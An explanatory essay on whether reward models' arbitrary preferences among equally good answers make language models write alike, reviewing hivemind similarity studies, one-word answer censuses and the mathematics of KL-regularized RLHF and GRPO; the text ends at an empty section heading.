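# Do reward models' arbitrary preferences among good answers make AI models write and think alike?

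## How evaluators shape models, and what the question asks

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a set of probabilities. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained in several stages. Developers first train the model to predict text, then show it examples of good answers, and then score the answers it writes and train it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from an evaluator, which can be human raters, another language model acting as judge, or a reward model, a neural network trained on comparisons of answers to give each answer a single number.

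Many requests have a large number of good answers, but assistants tend to return to a few of them. One suspected cause is the evaluator, which may arbitrarily rank one answer above others that are equally good. Training may then turn that preference into a habit. If evaluators at different companies share the same preferences, their models could develop the same habits independently.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, and made the results their leading illustration of sameness in *Artificial Hivemind*. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. A sculptor appeared in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6% (the shares overlap because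 some answers offered several metaphors). The river and the pickpocket are both acceptable answers. The example makes models look more alike than most other topics would, since time was one of the least varied of the twelve that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

### From base model to assistant

After the first stage, the model is a base model, which can continue a text but has not learned to answer requests. If prompted with "Write a metaphor about time", it may well continue with "Write a metaphor about love", as a school worksheet would. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a similar example in which a base model follows a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. When a base model does produce a metaphor, its habits come from its training text, which presumably often compared time to a river.

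Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects requests paired with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers, again by predicting the next piece of text. The model now responds to a request for a metaphor with a metaphor. According to Lambert, the recipe for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, became the standard, and it called for about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million, mostly written by other language models. If those examples are full of river metaphors, the model will use river metaphors too, before any reward model has scored its answers.

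Next, the model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater says which is better. People find this easier than writing a good answer themselves. The rater's choice only ranks one answer above the other, and Lambert points out that both may be right, or both wrong. The developer trains a reward model on many thousands of these comparisons, usually by taking a language model and giving it a new final layer that outputs a single number. The reward model can then score any number of answers that no rater has seen.

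The last step is preference optimization. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs of answers that raters compared, so the raters' choices still guide how it changes. RLHF usually also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, which is the model from which reinforcement learning starts. The strength of this KL penalty is written β. The smaller β is, the further a modest difference in score can move the model from its starting point.

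Training has grown more complicated since 2022. Leading models go through many rounds of it, and some developers train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one model at the end. Language models do some of the work of comparing answers, though how much is unknown outside the companies. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer in place of the reward model. Training on requests where quality is a matter of taste, such as writing a good metaphor, still depends on the preferences of people or models.

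### What a score can record

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a score *r*, and that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both changes nothing. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 0.2 gives 55%, 1 gives 73% and 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If 55 raters in 100 choose the river over the weaver, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2.

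People can use this formula without believing that human values are single numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to a messier process, in which raters' fatigue, instructions, expertise and disagreements over values all affect the labels.

The score cannot record that two answers are different and equally good. It gives each answer a single number, and when two answers have the same number, the formula gives 50%. But it would also give 50% if half the raters loved the river and hated the weaver while the other half felt the reverse, or if the two answers were the same river sentence with a comma moved. Because each number describes only one answer, it cannot record a relation between answers, such as that a user would be glad to see both. If the river and the weaver have equal scores, a model that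 wrote the river every time would earn the same average score as a model that alternated between them.

The way developers collect comparisons makes even equal scores hard to reach. Some forms let raters declare a tie, but others, such as an eight-point scale in early work at Anthropic, have no midpoint. The developers there also reduced each rating to a win or loss before training. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives examples of near-equal pairs labeled this way. In one, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user has in mind. Ten reward models gave the two answers scores that differed by 0.0027 on average, yet the dataset lists one as the winner.

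Liu and colleagues propose an extension of the formula that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It adds a number θ, at least 1, for how readily raters call a tie:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta\, e^{r_B}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the probability of a tie is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), so with θ = 3 half the raters would call it a tie. The data can then record that two answers are equally good, but still not that they differ in other ways.

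Forced choices need not bias the scores toward the river. If raters choose at random when two answers tie, as Liu and colleagues assume, the river and the weaver win equally often in the long run and the fitted gap between them is zero. But datasets rarely contain enough judgments of any one pair for the wins to even out. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which three to five people judged each pair, and common practice is to keep only the majority vote. A three-to-two split is then recorded the same way as a unanimous vote, and the network is trained to predict the recorded winner from whatever features of the text help.

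### Quirks, majority preferences and noise

Suppose a reward model scores the river answer 0.2 above the weaver answer. The gap may be accurate, perhaps because 55% of people do prefer the river answer. If the trained model then gives the river answer nearly every time, one could still object to how training used the score, but not to the score itself.

The gap may also be noise, an accident of these two sentences or of the few raters who saw similar ones. The weaver sentence might score higher if the answers were reworded or the reward model were retrained on fresh comparisons. The test is whether the gap persists across new wordings and prompts. Noise has no consistent direction, so it should largely cancel over many prompts. Scoring the same pair twice is a poor test because a reward model normally returns the same score both times.

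A quirk is a repeatable difference in how a reward model scores acceptable answers, meaning answers to the same prompt that informed people would judge about equally good. The difference reflects neither quality nor what raters prefer overall. For example, a reward model would have a quirk if it gave higher scores to answers with water imagery, whatever the topic, and raters showed no such preference. This quirk could easily have begun as noise, if raters happened to choose the answer that mentioned a river in a few close comparisons and the network generalized from those choices.

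Distinguishing a reward model's quirk from a slight majority preference requires new human judgments of the same answers, because scores alone can show that a difference recurs but not whether people share it. Quirks are therefore easiest to identify on questions designed to have equally good answers. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for reward models, includes 102 prompts of this type, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", to test for "arbitrary preferences among equivalent correct answers". A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right answers. Metaphors are harder to judge this way, because informed people can reasonably differ over which is better.

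Raters do disagree, mostly for reasons other than carelessness. Zhang and colleagues found that more than 75% of the disagreements in their two datasets involved matters such as length, complexity or a prompt open to several readings. An even vote may therefore come from two groups with firm and opposite tastes. A reward model that favors one group's taste does not reflect what raters as a whole prefer, and if it does so consistently between answers that are about equally good, its preference meets the definition of a quirk.

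### What counts as sameness

Two answers can be alike in style, ideas or opinion. "Time is a river that never turns back" and "Like a river, time runs one way only" share an idea but differ in wording. A river metaphor and a weaver metaphor share a style if each is one sentence with a dash in the middle and a moral at the end. Similarity of opinion matters on contested questions, as when many people ask an assistant about abortion or taxes and all hear the same view. An evaluator that rewards dashes might make every answer similar in style without affecting the choice of metaphor, so evidence of similar style is not enough to show similar ideas or opinions.

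Jiang and colleagues distinguish intra-model repetition, in which one model gives similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly, from inter-model homogeneity, in which different models give similar answers to the same question. Repetition often goes with mode collapse, in which a model's probability has concentrated on a few of the answers it could give. If one company's model always wrote about rivers and another's always wrote about weavers, both would be repetitive, but they would not resemble each other. So a quirk found in only one company's evaluator can explain repetition in that company's model, but it would tend to make that model less like the others.

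### The causal chain

For evaluator quirks to explain why models write and think alike, four things have to be true.

1. Evaluators separate acceptable answers, giving them noticeably different scores.
2. They do so in the same direction across prompts, so that training meets a steady push.
3. Training carries the push into the model, which then gives the favored kind of answer more often than it did before.
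4. For between-model sameness, the evaluators of different developers share the quirk.

Evidence for one link does little to support the others. For example, Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that most raters had called a tie. The reward models they tested still gave the higher-scoring answer an average chance of winning between 58% and 76%, depending on the model and dataset. This result is relevant to separation but leaves direction open, because the higher-scoring answer's average would be above 50% even if the scores were pure noise.

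Early evidence is mixed on whether evaluators share quirks. For *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten openly available reward models score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed considerably, even between reward models from the same developer. But the models also generally overvalued frequent words, a tendency that different companies' evaluators might share. Companies' own reward models are mostly private, so outsiders have to infer what they are like from open ones.

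### Rival causes

People can easily blame the evaluator too soon for a model's repetitive answers. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described, in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an OpenAI model that gave nearly the same reply each time to the question "are bugs real?" and disproportionately chose 97 when asked for a random number. The post's original title attributed this to RLHF, and none of the dozens of people janus discussed the model with over several months objected. Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that the collapse was stronger in this model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples, than in models trained with RLHF. Evaluators may still have contributed, because someone had to rate those samples.

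At least six other causes could produce the same symptoms. Base models may already be alike because their developers train them on much the same text. The example answers in SFT may also be narrow. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found that one version of the open model Olmo 3 lost most of its variety of meaning during SFT, when it was trained on examples from just two other models. Raters also have their own tastes, including a typicality bias, which is a preference for familiar, probable text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), this bias persists however much preference data a developer collects. A reward model that reproduces it is accurately reflecting its raters' preferences.

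The training objective may narrow a model even when the scores are right, because its ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by an exponential function of its score (*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, 2026). Training is also meant to remove bad answers, which removes some variety, so Karouzos and colleagues measure variety among correct answers separately. Finally, developers deliberately shape their assistants' character. A company that wants even-handed replies on abortion will get similar replies even if the evaluator has no quirks.

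## How alike model outputs are: measurements and disputes

Researchers disagree about how much similarity between model outputs there is to explain. They dispute some of the facts, but they disagree more about measurement, including what counts as similar and how similar we should expect two good answers to the same request to be.

### The hivemind measurements

Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, in a dataset called Infinity-Chat. The dataset also includes human ratings of some answers, which help show whether evaluators agree with people. The researchers had 25 models each answer 100 of the requests 50 times, for 1,250 answers per request.

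To compare so many answers they used an embedding model, a network that converts a text into a list of numbers. Its developers train it to give texts with related meanings similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists *x* and *y* is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, for how much a text concerns time, water and cloth. One river metaphor might get (3, 2, 0), another river metaphor (3, 3, 0), and a weaver metaphor (3, 0, 2). The two river metaphors have a similarity of 15/(√13 × √18), or 0.98. The first river metaphor and the weaver metaphor share no image, but their similarity is still 9/13, or 0.69, because both are about time, as the request required. Real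 embeddings are much longer and their individual numbers don't have such clear meanings, but a shared topic raises the similarity in the same way.

Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity between all pairs of a model's 50 answers to the same request. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For answers from two different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the models. The 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each request came from about eight different models. If each model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would have come from one model.

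The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). Most later work on the subject builds on its numbers or disputes them.

### What the numbers should be compared with

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers are when they are not especially alike. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with pairs of answers to different requests. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph on what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this comparison and found a median similarity of about 0.11. They object that any two sensible answers to the same request would score far higher than 0.11, whether people or models wrote them.

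Schaeffer and colleagues therefore built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Jiang and colleagues shared the answers, which came from 43 of the original study's models. In one version of the baseline, an algorithm groups the embeddings of answers to 50 requests, and each pair comes from two different groups. Because this version relies on the same embeddings it is meant to check, Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model read answers to 15 of the requests and label each answer's main idea.

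| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, grouped by embedding | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, labeled by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported them | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a test in which Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to increase variety. Their figures for ordinary sampling were at least as high.

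So two answers can pass 0.8 and still have different ideas, and a good part of the reported similarity comes from answering the same request. But the original pairs pass 0.8 more often than the different-idea pairs do, 1.9 times as often with one method and 3.1 times with the other. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this remaining effect is real. It may be an underestimate, because the different-idea pairs are also model answers, and if models share a style that makes even different ideas sound alike, those pairs already include some of that similarity.

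People's answers to the same requests would settle this, but nobody has a good set of them. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three requests, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. This lack of data matters especially for the time metaphors. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does it constantly might be copying a human habit fairly accurately or exaggerating it.

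The count of eight models has a similar problem. If the models were completely interchangeable, 50 answers drawn at random from the 1,250 would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, which suggests that models overlap a good deal but remain distinguishable. No one knows how many of 25 human writers would appear in such a group.

The critics also dispute how the hivemind paper describes the time metaphors. Its first version, from October 27, 2025, states that the answers form "just two primary clusters", rivers and weavers, though it calls the weavers "a secondary one". Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label the metaphors in each answer from the 43 models, and found that 90.2% mentioned a river, 4.5% a thief and only 3.3% anything to do with weaving. The original figure showed a different set of 25 models. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own newer set of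 answers, 80.5% mentioned a river, as did 85.1% of the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor.

The correction replaces two clusters with one dominant image and a long list of rare ones, which hardly makes the models look more varied. The rare images have some practical importance because they show that models can produce alternatives without retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues increased the measured variety just by rewording the request.

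### Similar content, different wording

Even with a good baseline, a single similarity score misses much of what people notice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of answers, most taken unchanged from Infinity-Chat and some edited to vary their form. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity and 1 out of 5 for similarity of form. Across all the pairs, embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning and 0.140 with their ratings of similarity in form, which was too weak to distinguish from chance. Matching the answers sentence by sentence raised the correlation for meaning to 0.606.

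Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 recent models on 279 requests, using 25 measures that ranged from shared phrases to the use of lists and headings. To put the measures on one scale, they calculated

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

where *D* is the average difference between two answers: from the same model for *intra*, from different models for *inter*, and from randomly chosen models and requests for *random*. *N* is 1 if two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 if they differ as much as a random pair of answers. For embeddings the differences are 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895, so *N* is 0.905. It is only 0.341 for BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and 0.115 for the way answers open.

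The embedding figure needs some caution because random pairs mostly answer different requests, so they provide the same easy comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticized. The raw differences look less extreme, with two answers from different models about 1.7 times as far apart as two from the same model. Still, it is believable that models generally cover much the same content but word it differently and have their own ways of starting and finishing.

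Evaluator quirks shared across companies could therefore help explain the common content, but not the distinctive openings and closings. Quirks of a single company's evaluator could explain those, but the company's example answers could explain them just as well.

### One-word answers

Counting identical answers measures similarity without embeddings. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave models requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The first version, from July 2026, covered 44 models and 31 requests. By October, the census covered 105 models and 96 requests, and each model normally answered each request eight times.

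Oak made up 95% of the trees, hammer 95% of the tools and carrot 92% of the vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80%. Answers in other categories varied much more (the most common virtue, honesty, made up 23%). In the median category, the top answer's share was 58%. When Parikh asked for any word at all, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

The one-word format does not seem to cause this. Without the length limit, oak still led 95% of the replies, though the favorite painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh. Small changes in wording can matter more. Models asked for a gemstone chose diamond 30% of the time, but when Parikh asked 44 of them for "a precious stone", the share was 88%. A figure for one category is therefore a poor guide to how concentrated a model's answers are in general.

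Models are also not just choosing the most common word. "Potato" is more frequent in ordinary text than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. In only 14 of the 96 categories, the models' top answer was also the one most frequent in ordinary text, out of all the answers they gave. The optimal-token study found that some reward models overvalue frequent words, but that tendency alone would not lead a model to choose "carrot" over "potato".

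Parikh also compared the models with people, using lists that US undergraduates wrote around 2004. The students named as many members of a category as they could, and Parikh took the first one each student wrote. In 18 of the 20 comparable categories, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students'. The top answer averaged 69% of model answers and 36% of student answers. For trees, oak made up 95% of model answers and 31% of student answers. Orange was the first fruit that 14% of students listed, but it made up only 3 of 828 model answers.

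Some of that gap could come from counting each model eight times and each student once. Parikh checked this on 14 categories by giving each model one vote, for its most frequent answer. The top answer then had 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The hivemind study had no human comparison, and this is the closest substitute. It suggests that models narrow the range of human answers, at least for simple categories. The experiment isn't matched, though, because writing a list is a different task from choosing one word. A more varied group of people than American undergraduates would probably have widened the gap.

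Some models were more conventional than others. Parikh scored each model in bits by how rare its answers were among those of the other models. Each extra bit means that the other models were, on average, half as likely to give that model's answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, 5.30. When models avoided the favorite answer, they tended to agree on the second choice too. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

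### Whether models are becoming more alike

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) looked for a trend over time in how similar models' answers are, using 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They gave each model the 100 Infinity-Chat requests and the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. They then sorted the models into nine release periods and compared models from different companies within each period. They measured cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity), so a smaller distance means more similar answers.

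On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the more realistic Infinity-Chat requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each company, and the distance trended downward every time, so the direction looks reliable for these models and this measure. They collected only one answer per model for each request, so they couldn't measure whether each model was becoming more repetitive.

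Qiu and colleagues could examine that too, because they had at least 30 answers per model for each request. They followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. The average difference between answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 measures, and on 17 of those the models became more repetitive. The average difference between models changed significantly on 21 measures, and on 14 of those the models became less alike.

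Models from different families became more alike by embedding similarity, as Patel and colleagues had found, with the distance between them falling by 10.0%. But the difference measured sentence by sentence rose by 9.6%. Models became much more similar in whether they used lists, while the ways they ended their answers diverged sharply. The comparison covers only 15 models, whose sizes and designs also changed over the period, so it cannot show what caused these changes.

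The census results are also mixed. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional from release to release, while several of Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude models became less so. When Parikh compared only models of similar size, there was no clear trend across the six major companies. The evidence that models are converging is therefore stronger for their general subject matter than for their wording or their choice of a single answer. There is broader evidence that repetition within each model is growing, at least among open models.

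### When sameness is correct

Some requests should get the same answer every time. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) divides requests into eight kinds, based on the differences between answers that a user would find meaningful.

| Kind of request | Example | What can usefully vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
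| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die | The outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Encyclopedia question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
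| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Elements such as tone, plot or genre |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The view taken |

A model is right to find nine divisors of 196 every time, even if it could explain the result in several ways, but one that always tells the same riddle is not much use to someone who wants a second one. Oak belongs in the second row. It is a good answer for a person who asks once, and the sameness becomes a problem only when someone asks repeatedly or when many people rely on the answers. The same goes for recurring names in fiction, which someone who read only one story would not notice.

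Jain and colleagues tested the scheme in a small study where people judged whether pairs of GPT-4o's answers were meaningfully different. Embedding distance correlated with the majority's judgment at 0.78, while the judgments of language models told what kind of difference to look for correlated at 0.90 to 0.94. For questions with one correct answer, the correlation for embedding distance was only 0.43, since two answers can give the same fact in different words.

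Answers can be too varied even where variety is desirable, so *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses the variety found among people as its target. It compares the probability that two answers from a model match with the probability that two people's answers match. For a survey question, each probability is the sum of the squared probabilities of the options. If 50% of people agree, 30% disagree and 20% are unsure, two people's answers match with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. If a model gives those answers 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.665. Dividing the model's probability by the people's gives a ratio of 1.75, and any ratio above 1 means that the model is less varied than people.

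Four small open models answered questions from three large social surveys while playing the part of various demographic groups. Three of them were clearly too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to the human level. When the same models wrote solutions to coding problems, the two Gemma models' programs were more alike than human ones, but the two Qwen models' programs were less alike. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may be mistakes, because the human programs had all passed their tests while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

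Training on human answers moved the ratios toward 1 from both directions. After about 3,000 examples, every median in the surveys was within 10% of the human level. Excess uniformity is therefore not universal among language models or inherent in them.

The census also includes cases where models' answers varied too much. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, but models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others. Phi-4's variety score was high partly because some of its answers did not fit the category, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather. A model can be unusual because it draws on a wide range of good answers or because it is unreliable, so a variety score should be paired with a check on quality.

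### From similarity to its cause

These measurements all describe finished models, which reflect everything their developers did. If two companies' models both choose oak, the cause could just as well be shared training text or example answers as shared evaluator quirks. Jiang and colleagues leave a full causal analysis to others.

The way a company runs its model can also affect how conventional its answers are. Parikh tested 25 models whose step-by-step reasoning could be switched off. Their average score was 2.10 bits without reasoning and 1.54 with it, so reasoning made the same models' answers more conventional.

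DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 share a base model, but they score 1.61 and 3.23 bits in the census, and their favorite answers differ in 40 of the 96 categories. Training after the base model must account for much of that gap. But DeepSeek both continued the model's training and changed its reinforcement learning between the two versions, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the evaluator from that of the new data. To do that, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different evaluators and keep everything else the same.

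## What training does with a small difference in score

Suppose a reward model scores one good metaphor 0.05 higher than another. Whether users of the finished model would notice depends on how strongly training responds to that gap. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a formula gives the probability of each answer that training would reach if it ran perfectly and for long enough.

### The ideal solution

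Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives answer *y*, π_ref(y) for its probability in the reference model, and R(y) for its score. Training tries to make the average score, minus the penalty, as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(y)] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The second average is the KL divergence. It is zero when the model matches the reference model, and it grows as the two move apart. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, find the solution by merging the two averages:

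$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. It doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so *J* is largest when π equals π*. In the ideal solution, then, an answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(R/β). Dividing one answer's probability by another's removes *Z*:

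$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

A small β therefore magnifies the gap in score. The magnified gap is a difference in *log* probability, so the odds grow exponentially with it. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that with β at 0.001, a gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely before training.

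Take three acceptable metaphors for time, with scores that differ by 0.05 at each step.

| Metaphor | Reference model | Score | Ideal, β = 0.1 | Ideal, β = 0.01 | Ideal with equal scores, any β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 50% | 1.00 | 33% | 0.01% | 50% |
| Thief | 30% | 1.05 | 32% | 1% | 30% |
| Weaver | 20% | 1.10 | 35% | 99% | 20% |

At β = 0.01, a trivial preference of the evaluator decides almost every answer. At β = 0.1, the same preference makes the model's answers more varied than before training, because it happens to favor answers that the reference model gave less often. The river and the weaver are equally likely when β is about 0.11. If the scores were reversed, with the river at 1.10, the river's share would rise to 66% at β = 0.1 and 99.6% at β = 0.01. So an evaluator's arbitrary preference doesn't always reduce variety, but at β = 0.01 it does in both cases.

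The last column shows that equal scores preserve the reference model's imbalance among the answers, whatever the value of β. To get all three metaphors equally often, a developer would have to reward the rarer ones more, as GX-Chen and colleagues propose.

Some researchers blame the direction in which the usual penalty measures distance, and would measure it from the reference model to the new model instead. GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the solution for that case, β π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.01, it gives the three metaphors probabilities of about 5%, 6% and 89%. This is less extreme than with the usual penalty, but one metaphor still dominates.

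### A bare majority is enough

None of this requires a quirk. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what happens when the reward model is a faithful Bradley–Terry model of its raters. If a share *p* of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the gap in score is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Putting that into the ideal solution gives

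$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the model would give each of the two answers as often as raters choose it. But Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. The same holds for DPO, which has the same ideal solution.

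| Raters' split | Gap in score | Odds at β = 1 | Odds at β = 0.1 | Odds at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 0.04 | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 55 to 45 | 0.20 | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 520 million to 1 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 | over 10¹⁷ to 1 |
| 80 to 20 | 1.39 | 4 to 1 | 1 million to 1 | over 10⁶⁰ to 1 |

In the first row, 49% of raters prefer the losing answer, but at β = 0.01 the model gives it less than 2% of the time. Slocum and colleagues say that even if people don't care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, the trained model may choose the same one nearly every time. Training could also affect how models reason. In another of their examples, 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use classical geometry and 40% use coordinates. A model that almost always tries the classical method will keep failing if only coordinates work.

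If raters split 60 to 40 because some of them misread the answers, it is sensible to choose the majority's answer every time, as in a vote. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in their training dataset, and that much of this may be random error. They suggest such error as one reason why quality dropped when they moved their own models far toward proportional answers. But a 60-to-40 split produces the same gap in score whether it comes from error or from taste.

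They attribute the lost variety to the KL penalty, because one number, β, controls both how varied the answers stay and how closely they follow the reference model. But dropping the penalty would reduce variety further. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without it, the ideal solution puts all the probability on the top-scoring answer, even if its score is only slightly higher than the others.

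A reference model that strongly favors one answer can also outweigh the raters' preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse". Suppose the reference model gives the river 99% of the time and the weaver 1%, while 60% of raters prefer the weaver. Even at β = 1, the ideal solution gives the river 98.5% of the time. In experiments, two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, showed this kind of collapse.

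### Why real training departs from the ideal

These odds describe a model that has reached the ideal solution, so they are poor forecasts of an actual training run. Developers stop training early, which can leave a model well short of that solution, especially when β is small. Some developers use no penalty, and then the odds can keep growing until the model gives only the highest-scoring answer, so the stopping point matters even more.

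Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, has the model write several answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and, in the standard version, divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This gives the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability.

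Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the gaps between scores. If a group contains one of each of the three metaphors, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and they would be the same if the scores were 1, 6 and 11. With only two answers in a group, the advantages depend only on which one scored higher, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from recommendation, where the reward is the share of 40 people who named an item. An item that one person named can receive the same advantage as one that all 40 named. But that is a worst case, and this scaling helped in some of the same experiments.

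In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect with a reward model that scores general chat. They argue that when scores are close together and noisy, the division magnifies the noise. Their starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged 5.28 meaningfully different answers per prompt on a test of variety. The average fell to 2.08 after standard GRPO and to 2.28 after GRPO without the division. Removing the division recovered only a small part of the lost variety, but it also raised the model's win rate on a test of quality from 49% to 53%, so it is probably a good idea.

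Not every training run reduces variety this much. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a different small model, Qwen3-1.7B, against a different reward model. The number of distinct answers out of ten fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with GRPO and to 3.88 with a related algorithm, changes well within the margin of error. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why one model lost more than half its variety and the other almost none. Nobody could have predicted either result from the ideal solution alone.

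### Can equal scores collapse too?

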